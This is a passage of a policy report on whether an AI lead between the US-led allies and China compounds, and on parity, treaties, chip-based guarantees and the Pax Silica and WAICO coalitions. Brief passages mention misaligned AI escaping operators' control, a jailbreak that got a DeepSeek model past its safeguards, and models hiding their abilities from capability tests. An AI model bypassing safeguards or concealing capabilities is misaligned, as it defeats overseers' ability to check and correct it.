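| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 34% / 38% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 27% / 33% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 23% / 34% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 16% / 21% | 62% / 58% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but barely changed how often gaps closed. A "decisive" advantage can be small. After 20 years, leaders in the middle column's runs were on average only about 30% richer than followers.

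Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. Another 80 came from reinvesting income in hardware, and only two came from the loop between use and improvement alone. That loop rarely produces such a gap by itself because growing deployment soon runs into a shortage of hardware. A shorter online summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

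These results depend heavily on the range chosen for λx. Positive values make up 62.5% of it, which guaranteed that about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would diverge. About 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap. Among the other 1,500 or so, the gap closed in more than half and reached a hundredfold in only about 5%. The finding that half of all runs ended in extreme dominance is therefore not an estimate of how likely that outcome is. In this model, extreme dominance without an intelligence explosion is possible but uncommon.

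### When a follower can still change the outcome

Sytsma also tested two strategies for a follower, each starting once the leader's income was five times the follower's. Under "full-stack denial", the follower obstructs the leader's research, hardware and reinvestment. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower uses tools such as technical standards and procurement rules to limit the spread of the leader's AI. The table shows how often each strategy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

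| Follower's strategy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial didn't prevent the gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with an intelligence explosion and 6.9 years without one. The right-hand column is less certain because it covers only about 80 runs.

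The flywheel example shows why denial works when there is no explosion. With scarce hardware and no intervention, the gaps double every four and a half years. Medium denial lengthens that to nearly 13 years, and strong denial to more than a century. But even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, so a run that starts with λx at 0.3 still diverges. Denial therefore does poorly against an intelligence explosion partly because Sytsma modeled it as weak.

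Acting earlier helps most against an intelligence explosion. In runs with an explosion, strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap about 25% of the time when it began early, compared with 11.5% when it began at a fivefold gap. Without an explosion, starting early made weak and medium denial more effective, but strong denial worked about equally well across the earlier starting points. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than strength. That fits the explosion runs better than the others, in which strong denial succeeded three times as often as weak denial even when denial began at a fivefold gap.

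### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Because an intelligence explosion has so much influence on the result, the most useful evidence is whether AI already speeds up its own development. AI is doing more of the work. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). It did none of the measured work with full autonomy, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of it, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026).

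Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how automated the company's work is, based on about 15,000 tasks drawn from internal records such as messages and documents. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, so Anthropic relied on its own product for both steps. The company plans to give outside evaluators access to check such measures.

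The share of tasks that Claude led also doesn't measure how much faster research became. If those tasks had taken 26% of researchers' time and now took none, while everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Help with the remaining tasks could raise that considerably, but the fourfold speed-up that Sytsma assumed would need much more automation than that 26%.

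Some research depends on judgement about what to try next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, at difficult points in real projects, Claude's choice of next step was as good as the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. This suggests that AI is taking on more than routine coding, although the test came from Anthropic, which makes Claude.

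OpenAI's data provide the most striking sign of faster progress. A language model first learns by predicting text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI published this loss for 13 of its models, tested on code from its own files. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

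AI assistance is one possible cause, but gw (2026) proposed a more ordinary one in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research and spare computing power at once. That would produce a sudden improvement followed by a return to a slower pace, whereas an intelligence explosion would keep accelerating. There is less than a year of data, which is too little to distinguish between the two patterns.

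METR researchers noted in December that two broad indices of AI capability had not broken from their trends when the loss data did, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain the gap, they suggested that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and pointed out that loss leaves out the later stage of training, which teaches models to solve problems and write code.

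Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an earlier speedup on three of four measures and dates it to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. If Anthropic adopted the same training method later than OpenAI, that could explain its recent acceleration without any contribution from AI systems doing research.

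λx concerns the gap between leader and follower, so even a real speed-up in research would not prove that it is positive. In the model, neither side would pull away if both sides' research sped up equally. During 2026, the lag between American and Chinese models first narrowed and then seems to have widened again. So there is good evidence that AI does a growing share of research, mixed evidence that this has made progress faster, and little sign yet of a self-reinforcing gap.

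Reinvestment in hardware is easier to see. American AI companies earn far more than Chinese ones, and the United States received 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% of the total since 2022. Part of that share is due to export controls rather than higher income. If the United States kept receiving 78% of new compute, its share of the total would rise to 78% at most. For reinvestment to keep widening the gap between the two sides' shares, the American share of new compute would have to keep rising.

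### What the models imply for an allied bloc

Davidson's argument favours a broad coalition. The United States has only a quarter of world output and the other allies on his list have about another quarter, so neither could be confident of outgrowing the rest of the world without the other. Together they would have to share key technologies among themselves while keeping them from authoritarian countries, and each additional member would be another place they could leak from.

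Sytsma's model includes only one leader and one follower. It can treat the allies as a single economy if they share AI, chips and investment. If the United States kept its best AI to itself, the other allies would be followers too, and the relevant gap would be between them and the United States. They could withhold some key technology, because they dominate lithography, chip fabrication and memory. The model's results suggest that this could greatly slow an American lead built on income and hardware, but could do little to slow an intelligence explosion.

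The model does not directly test allied chip controls on China, because in its experiments only the follower restricts the leader. Controls by the leader would slow the follower's catch-up in hardware, moving λh closer to zero and making divergence more likely. China, as the follower, could restrict the allies in turn by withholding gallium and rare earths. If China took the lead instead, the allies would need to act early.

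### War, changing economies and misaligned AI

Davidson sets aside military intervention, and Sytsma leaves out alliances and military power. Yet a country that expected to fall permanently behind might use force before the gap grew too large. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) include such conflict in a model of how two countries build up AI capacity. Each country can expand its supply of chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, and can also try to damage its rival's. They cite Iran's use of drones against data centres as an example. Their model has no numbers yet, so it can't show how often attacks would reverse a lead, but it does show one way a hardware advantage could be lost, since a rival can attack the leader's data centres.

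Sytsma's model also keeps its parameters constant for 20 years, but followers might try harder to copy the leader as they fell further behind. He notes that the gap could then become very large and stop growing, rather than grow without limit. He also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely. If people remained necessary for some work, additional AI would add less to output, and income gaps could still widen, but more slowly.

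Finally, Sytsma assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators want. If a system is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its operators did not intend, a country with more capable AI might not be more powerful. This matters most in an intelligence explosion, when the leading country would hand more and more research to AI and have less time to check it. The model would show a widening gap even if the leading government had lost control of the systems producing it.

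## Choosing between a lead, parity and agreed limits

An AI lead might fade or keep growing, so governments need to decide which outcome they want. The democratic allies could try to stay well ahead of China, which would not require a monopoly on advanced AI. They could aim for parity, where neither bloc is strong enough to coerce the other. Or they could negotiate limits, where both sides cap their AI development or let each other inspect it.

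People who mainly fear Chinese dominance tend to want a lead. Parity also guards against American dominance, which matters to allies that depend on Washington. Agreed limits appeal most to people who expect advanced AI to escape human control.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies should secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in the capability of their best models. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese developers from distilling American models. China then has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American models gain in 2028. The lead also attracts partner countries, which enlarge both the market for American AI and the coalition that sets its rules.

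In the other scenario, Washington has not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts AI to use faster than the democracies do, its hackers get into more foreign infrastructure, and its cheap data centres spread through poorer countries. The real gap between models, three to nine months in 2026, is closer to this scenario. If the gap is six months, the allies would have to at least double it to reach Anthropic's target.

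Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, which its paper does not mention. The policies it recommends would restrict its Chinese competitors' access to chips, stop them from copying its models and help American companies sell AI abroad. The lead it describes would also be more American than allied, because every frontier developer in its favourable scenario is based in the United States.

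### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Anthropic argues that a close race pushes companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments reluctant to regulate. A longer lead makes it easier to be cautious. If extra testing takes three months, a developer that is six months ahead gives up half its lead, while one that is 18 months ahead gives up a sixth.

Anthropic argues that Chinese developers are less careful, noting that only three of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about China reaching the frontier first, but they do not show that close competition caused the poor safeguards or that a bigger American lead would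 make American companies more careful.

American companies also compete with one another, and the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic are close in ability. If either company paused for three months, it might stay ahead of China and still lose customers to the other. The government would probably have to make all the American companies slow down for the country to use its lead to spend more time on safety.

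The US government has shown little sign of using its AI lead to make room for safety rules. In September 2026, President Donald Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Straits Times report. Critics of seeking a lead can take this as proof that a government trying to lead will resist safety rules. Supporters can answer that the lead was only a few months, and that a longer one would have made him less worried. Nobody has yet observed a two-year lead, so the evidence fits both views.

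Max Tegmark, in his reply to Amodei's entente proposal, objected that pursuing a decisive lead is what starts the race. Against this, Anthropic's paper notes that China began its major programmes to build a chip industry before the United States restricted its supply of chips. That is good evidence that China would compete anyway, but weaker evidence that it would move just as fast, because an American plan to lock in a lead gives Beijing a new reason to spend more and test less.

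The dispute also depends on how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A lead of 12 to 24 months would allow a longer pause, but only once, because pausing uses up the lead. Such a pause could be enough if the remaining safety problems take months to solve. If they take decades, as Scher and colleagues think possible, no realistic lead would be long enough.

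### The risk of preventive attack

A large lead could also provoke a war. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a rival that fears the United States will use powerful AI to threaten its survival. The rival might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war and even if its fear were mistaken. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the United States would need to reduce the harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept, which may never be possible.

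Researchers disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. Patell and Guest point out that a rival would probably be unsure whether AI can produce a decisive advantage, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether the United States would use that advantage against it.

Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible. If it is, they see a 50% chance that the United States will get it first, and then a 40% chance that Washington will use it to threaten China's survival. The overall danger is 10% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4). If Washington could persuade them that the chance of it using the advantage this way was only 10%, the overall danger would fall to 2.5%. Partial reassurance might therefore be enough to make war look like the greater risk.

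### How a leader could show restraint

Promises alone provide little reassurance, because an aggressive state would make the same promises while it waited to become dominant. Patell and Guest therefore examine signals that involve some loss for the leader. The table shows four kinds, which differ in when the loss occurs and whether it depends on the leader's later behaviour.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Main weakness |
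|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to respect other states' sovereignty | A dominant state may no longer care about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending on research to make AI obey such a pledge | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing that spending every year | An aggressive state would pay too |
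| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Handing assets to a third party | The assets may come to matter too little |

All of these signals have two problems. Consequences serious enough to restrain the United States today might not restrain it if it became far more powerful. Its intentions could also change, since voters can replace a cautious president with an aggressive one, and gaining power could make a leader more aggressive.

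Escrow, the last signal in the table, shows how hard it is to set the penalty for breaking a promise. Suppose the United States handed over assets worth 10% of its annual output. If AI then made its economy ten times as large, those assets would be worth only 1% of output. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips instead. The United States could keep many of its chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. Washington would need to have little control over the host, so chips in Japan or Germany might not reassure Beijing.

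Congress could provide another signal by requiring presidents to consult it before using force. The wording would matter. For example, one earlier bill applied to combat by members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long, so it might not have covered a quick attack by autonomous weapons. The signal would also work only if Congress could restrain a president, and its ability to do so weakened in 2025.

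A more ambitious approach would make an attack impossible, for example by building AI that refuses to help threaten another state's survival. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. China would also need proof that the United States had no secret models without the restriction. Even an AI system that always refused might invent something people could turn into a weapon, or help build a successor that did not refuse.

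Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to prove if a rival is certain that the United States will become dominant, and easier if the rival is unsure. They recommend combining several measures, and their conclusion favours starting early, while the lead is still modest and both sides are uncertain.

### Caps and vetoes built into chips

Parity avoids some of these problems because neither side has to trust the other to use overwhelming power well. But if leads in AI can compound, two equal blocs may not stay equal, so parity may need a way to hold back whichever side moves ahead.

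*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes enforcing agreed limits through the AI chips themselves. Each chip would have a second processor that could prove what the chip had been used for, or block uses that broke an agreed rule. Countries could use this to cap the compute used to train a model. They could also cap the total compute in their data centres, which would require only a reliable way of tracking chips.

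The hardware could also give each bloc a veto, because chips would need a continuing licence to operate and either bloc could disable much of the other's AI compute by withholding licences. Aarne and Petrie expect the veto to work mainly as a threat that the side behind could use to make the leader slow down or share its technology. The more hospitals and factories relied on AI, the more damage a bloc could do by carrying out the threat. If the United States alone held the allied bloc's veto, the other allies would gain no new protection against it.

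Each side would worry that the other had hidden a backdoor in the hardware. One solution is to put two security processors in each device, one made by each bloc, and lock the device if they disagree. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in 1,000, their chance of finding at least one compromised device would be:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

Here n is the number of compromised devices. The chance is about 63% for 1,000 devices but about 10% for 100. Sampling would therefore work better against a large secret training project than against the theft of a model, which might require only one compromised device.

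Better algorithms would gradually weaken a cap on training compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After three years at that rate, a training run at the cap would produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much compute at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed to about a seventh, equivalent to almost two years of ordinary progress.

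The side with more compute would also improve its algorithms faster, because it could run more AI systems as researchers. A cap on total compute would reduce that advantage. Countries could instead cap what models can do, but then they would need tests that developers could not cheat by hiding a model's abilities. Even under such a cap, a country with more chips could run more copies of an equally capable model.

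The two sides would probably want different agreements. Aarne and Petrie expect a leading state to prefer a narrower promise, such as not developing technology that could defeat another state's nuclear deterrent. A state that is behind has more reason to demand a cap, and to demand it early, while it still has military and economic leverage. Anthropic argues that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. A large lead might well get the United States better terms, but waiting for one would give China time to choose a more dangerous response.

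### A draft treaty on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, drafted an agreement that would stop both sides from advancing. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until they could do so safely. The researchers expect that developing it too early could cause human extinction.

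The draft limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

Training DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The treaty would ban new training runs even a quarter of that size, but people could keep using existing models.

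The treaty would also ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Someone could therefore break the rules with an unmonitored group of chips, but only slowly. If algorithms kept improving at the estimated rate, after three years the same chips could take about four weeks to train a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 FLOP at the start.

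For this reason, the draft also restricts research on more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues accept that such restrictions are usually a bad idea, but see no other way to keep the compute limits effective. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. But AI systems now do a growing share of research, so monitoring people may reveal less than it would have in 2025.

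Governments would combine sales records, electricity-use data, inspections and intelligence to find existing chips. They would respond to violations with sanctions at first, and could then disrupt a dangerous project. The restrictions would last until researchers had a multi-year record of solving safety problems and governments had strong controls on misuse.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead and many benefits of better AI, and that a government could abuse its monitoring powers. They consider those risks smaller than the risk that a few people gain control of a superintelligence.

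The United States and China would be the only initial members of the treaty's governing council. Scher and colleagues expect it might later admit other states with influence over AI development. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would have a strong claim to membership, because the coalition would need their help to track new chips.

### The 2026 talks between the United States and China

The 2026 talks were much less ambitious. Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

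The two governments described this agreement in almost the same way. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists both the dialogue and the channel. It also says the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese list refers only to AI.

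Neither account defines an incident, so each government could decide for itself that an embarrassing failure did not count. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

US officials were careful to limit the scope of the talks with China. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That would be more useful for safety than a general discussion, although sharing some tests could reveal what a model can do.

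Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether an officer had made a decision or only approved what a machine proposed.

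The United States kept pursuing a lead during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said that American companies' technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that competition would not affect the military agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

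China's proposals would give international institutions a larger role. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative called for all countries to have equal rights to develop AI, and opposed exclusive groups and barriers in the AI supply chain. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. These proposals would weaken the chip restrictions that help maintain the American lead, but they would not cap China's own training or compute. A country that is behind has good reason to favour such rules. Xi's interest in safety may also be genuine, and the best way to find out would be to ask for limits that China would find hard to accept.

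### Choosing an aim before limits are possible

In late 2026, the allies cannot rely on agreed limits, because neither the US nor China has accepted any cap on AI development and the hardware to enforce one is not ready. Parity without such limits would leave both sides in the close race that Anthropic warns about. A moderate lead is therefore the most practical aim for now, provided the allies use some of that lead to work on safety and show restraint while China is still uncertain about their intentions. If AI began to speed up its own development sharply, the case for limits would be much stronger, but there would be less time to negotiate them.

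The allies can prepare for that by learning where the world's AI chips are. They need this information to enforce export controls, and would need it to check whether the two blocs were level or China was keeping to a treaty. The most useful records begin with chip packaging in Taiwan.

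## Choosing coalition members and commitments

The United States cannot keep a lead over China alone, because its AI chips depend on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. The allies therefore have to decide which countries to work with and what to ask of them. They could form a bloc led by the United States, a coalition of middle powers without it, or several small groups, each with only the countries needed for one task.

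| Design | What it could supply | Whom it could resist | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led bloc | Frontier models, most of the world's compute and nearly every stage of chip-making | China, but not the United States | Washington cutting members off, or members doing little because they promised little |
| Middle powers without the United States | Lithography, fabrication, memory and packaging, but no frontier model | The United States on some issues; China only in part | Members' reliance on American defence, chip designs and software |
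| Small groups with complementary strengths | Everything needed for one task, such as controlling chip-making equipment | Any country outside the group, but only on that task | One indispensable member leaving |

### Who has joined Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the closest thing to a US-led AI bloc. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and seven more had joined by May 2026. Ten new partners, including the European Union, joined around the time of a June summit in Washington (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Italy signed at the end of July, bringing the total to 25, which matches the August count in ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*.

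The table uses the V-Dem and Freedom House test of democracy and excludes the EU from its counts because the EU is not a country.

| Joined | Signatories | Countries | Democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 | 6 |
| January to May 2026 | Finland, India, Norway, Philippines, Qatar, Sweden, United Arab Emirates | 7 | 3 |
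| June and July 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Italy, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama, and the EU | 10 | 8 |
| Total | | 24 | 17 |

Most Pax Silica countries are therefore democracies, but seven fail the test: Singapore, India, the Philippines, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, El Salvador and Kazakhstan.

Some of these seven countries have things the democracies want. Kazakhstan could supply critical minerals. According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, a planned investment fund would draw on SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the United Arab Emirates. Two of these three named investors come from countries that fail the test.

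The risk of including a non-democracy depends on its role in the coalition. If Kazakhstan changed sides, the allies would lose a source of minerals, whereas a Gulf government that seized a data centre could use the AI inside. The allies could reasonably accept minerals and money from countries they would not trust with their best models, but the Pax Silica Declaration does not distinguish between these roles.

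Taiwan and Canada, two important democracies, have not signed. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement. Canada attended the first summit as a guest, and Bean reports criticism that the grouping leaves out Canada and Mexico.

### What the members have promised

*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) contains almost no commitments that a government could clearly break. The signatories "encourage", "seek" and "intend", but they set no deadlines, financial contributions or penalties. Their firmest promise is only that they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology.

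The signatories recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on protecting sensitive technology, so each government can keep writing its own export rules. They also object to dumping and overcapacity, which are common complaints about Chinese industry, but they mention neither China nor democracy. The text does not bar members from joining other AI organisations.

These weak terms let a government join without giving up control of its own policy, which probably helps explain why membership more than tripled in eight months. The EU was able to sign while pursuing technological independence, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) even presents membership as a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty". But because the terms are weak, the 25 signatures are little evidence of what members would do in a crisis. The Lowy Institute's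 *Australia brings more than a quarry to Pax Silica* described the first summit as "clear on purpose yet vague on implementation".

At the June summit, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which favours pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The signatories agreed to cooperate on energy and minerals research and to explore exporting AI technology together. At least ten of the 35 are not members of Pax Silica, though some reports treat them all as members. Bahrain, for example, signed the statement without joining, as Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* reports.

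### What Pax Silica has delivered

Pax Silica has produced few concrete results. Tanner and colleagues report that the State Department invited applications in July 2026 for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. Even if all three received the maximum, they would total $150 million, or about 0.05% of private AI investment in the United States in 2025. The money would pay for a system to verify and speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a trial in Panama's ports. Bean suggests that tracking goods in real time could also help governments enforce export controls.

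The largest proposed project is a 4,000-acre industrial zone in the Philippines, and it has already caused a dispute over sovereignty. In May 2026, the head of the Philippine agency developing the site said that Washington had asked for US law to apply there and for American staff to have diplomatic immunity. The Philippine government refused. Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads Pax Silica, denied that the United States had sought immunity.

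Bean describes the grouping as a hub with spokes, because the United States makes a separate deal with each partner based on that partner's strengths. This is flexible, but it gives the partners little practice working with one another and leaves Washington with most of the bargaining power. The partners also have no collective protection if Washington withdraws something they rely on. In a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants said many signatories wanted assurances about access to American frontier models after the US government delayed one in June.

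### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has a rival grouping, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. Founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). WAICO had 38 members within about a month.

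WAICO differs in legal form from Pax Silica, which rests on a non-binding declaration. WAICO's founders agreed to create an independent intergovernmental organisation with a headquarters, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). But its stated aims are as broad as Pax Silica's, and include international cooperation and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair".

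China's pitch to these countries is "digital sovereignty", the idea that each state has a right to choose how it develops technology. Beijing set this out in a paper for a UN meeting in July, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). The idea appeals to governments that resent American restrictions and to those that do not want outsiders to question how they use AI on their own citizens.

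So far, WAICO offers its members little that they could not get without it. Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. If they all went to the 38 members, each would get about 26 a year. Participants in the July discussion thought China had helped other countries more by releasing open models, which anyone can download. They also noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined. In one description, WAICO was more about optics than clear commitments.

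### The draft letter of August 2026

In August 2026, the Reuters report *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* described a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The letter warned that a country joining China's framework would be excluded from the American coalition. Kazakhstan was the only country then known to have joined both.

In a draft quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, the State Department wrote that "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as "a commitment". This was a new interpretation, since the declaration did not require members to stay out of other groups. A country that signed in June could fairly object that Washington was adding a condition afterwards.

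The State Department was reasonably concerned that a member with close ties to Beijing might pass on any plans the coalition shares for protecting its supply chains. But joining WAICO is poor evidence of that risk. A country could join for the training places and still keep those plans secret, and a country outside WAICO could let smugglers ship chips to China. A rule about behaviour, such as requiring members to investigate suspicious chip exports, would address the danger more directly.

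The threat of exclusion also works only if membership is worth having. Stanciuc identifies shared AI investment opportunities as the main benefit of membership, but few have appeared. The threat is weakest against countries that the coalition needs more than they need it. Expelling Kazakhstan for working with China, for example, would leave China with less competition for Kazakhstan's minerals.

The letter gave Beijing a chance to present itself as the more open partner. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted observers who called the American demand coercive and contrasted it with China's approach. China does not ask WAICO members to leave Pax Silica, but it loses little by allowing them to belong to both, because WAICO has few technological secrets to protect.

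### What followed the letter

It is unclear whether the State Department ever sent the letter. In November, the United States took a different approach and asked a smaller group to agree on security. Ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

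The signatories of the AI security agreement planned five working groups but imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Kazakhstan did not sign, but neither did 14 other members of Pax Silica, so its absence does not show that Washington excluded it.

The smaller group is less democratic than Pax Silica as a whole, with six democracies out of ten. The Netherlands and Taiwan, the two places that matter most for making advanced chips, did not sign. A security agreement among these ten could help protect data centres and their chips, but it could not control lithography or most chip fabrication. China's Science and Technology Daily, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), attacked the group as an "exclusive small circle".

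WAICO does not seem to have lost any founders. When China ratified the agreement in November, its Foreign Ministry still counted 38 founding members, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post about a ministry briefing. So there is little sign that the American threat pulled countries away from China, although it may have discouraged some from joining.

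### A coalition without the United States

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to cooperate. He argued that a middle power negotiates from weakness when it deals with a dominant state alone, and that countries with no say in decisions end up being harmed by them. On AI, he wanted Canada to work with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between dominant states and hyperscalers.

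A coalition of middle powers that included the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would control most of the critical stages of chip-making. But no group of middle powers could come close to the $286 billion in AI investment that Brookings reports for the United States.

The allies on Davidson's list together produce about as much as the United States, so poverty does not explain this gap. To close it, they would have to devote roughly the same share of their output to AI as the United States does, and their investors have not been willing to.

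If ten governments each put $5 billion a year into a joint project, their combined $50 billion would be about 17% of American private AI investment in 2025. That would be too little to match the American industry, but it might be enough to build a good model some months behind the frontier. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among China's best known, plans to invest only about a third of $50 billion per year. The spending gap is therefore a strong argument against trying to overtake American companies, but a weaker one against building a fallback.

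Governments would also find it easier to raise the money than to agree on how to spend it. Each would want jobs and data centres at home, but ten separate projects with $5 billion each would be much less useful than one with $50 billion. The coalition would probably buy its chips from Nvidia, so the US government could still obstruct it.

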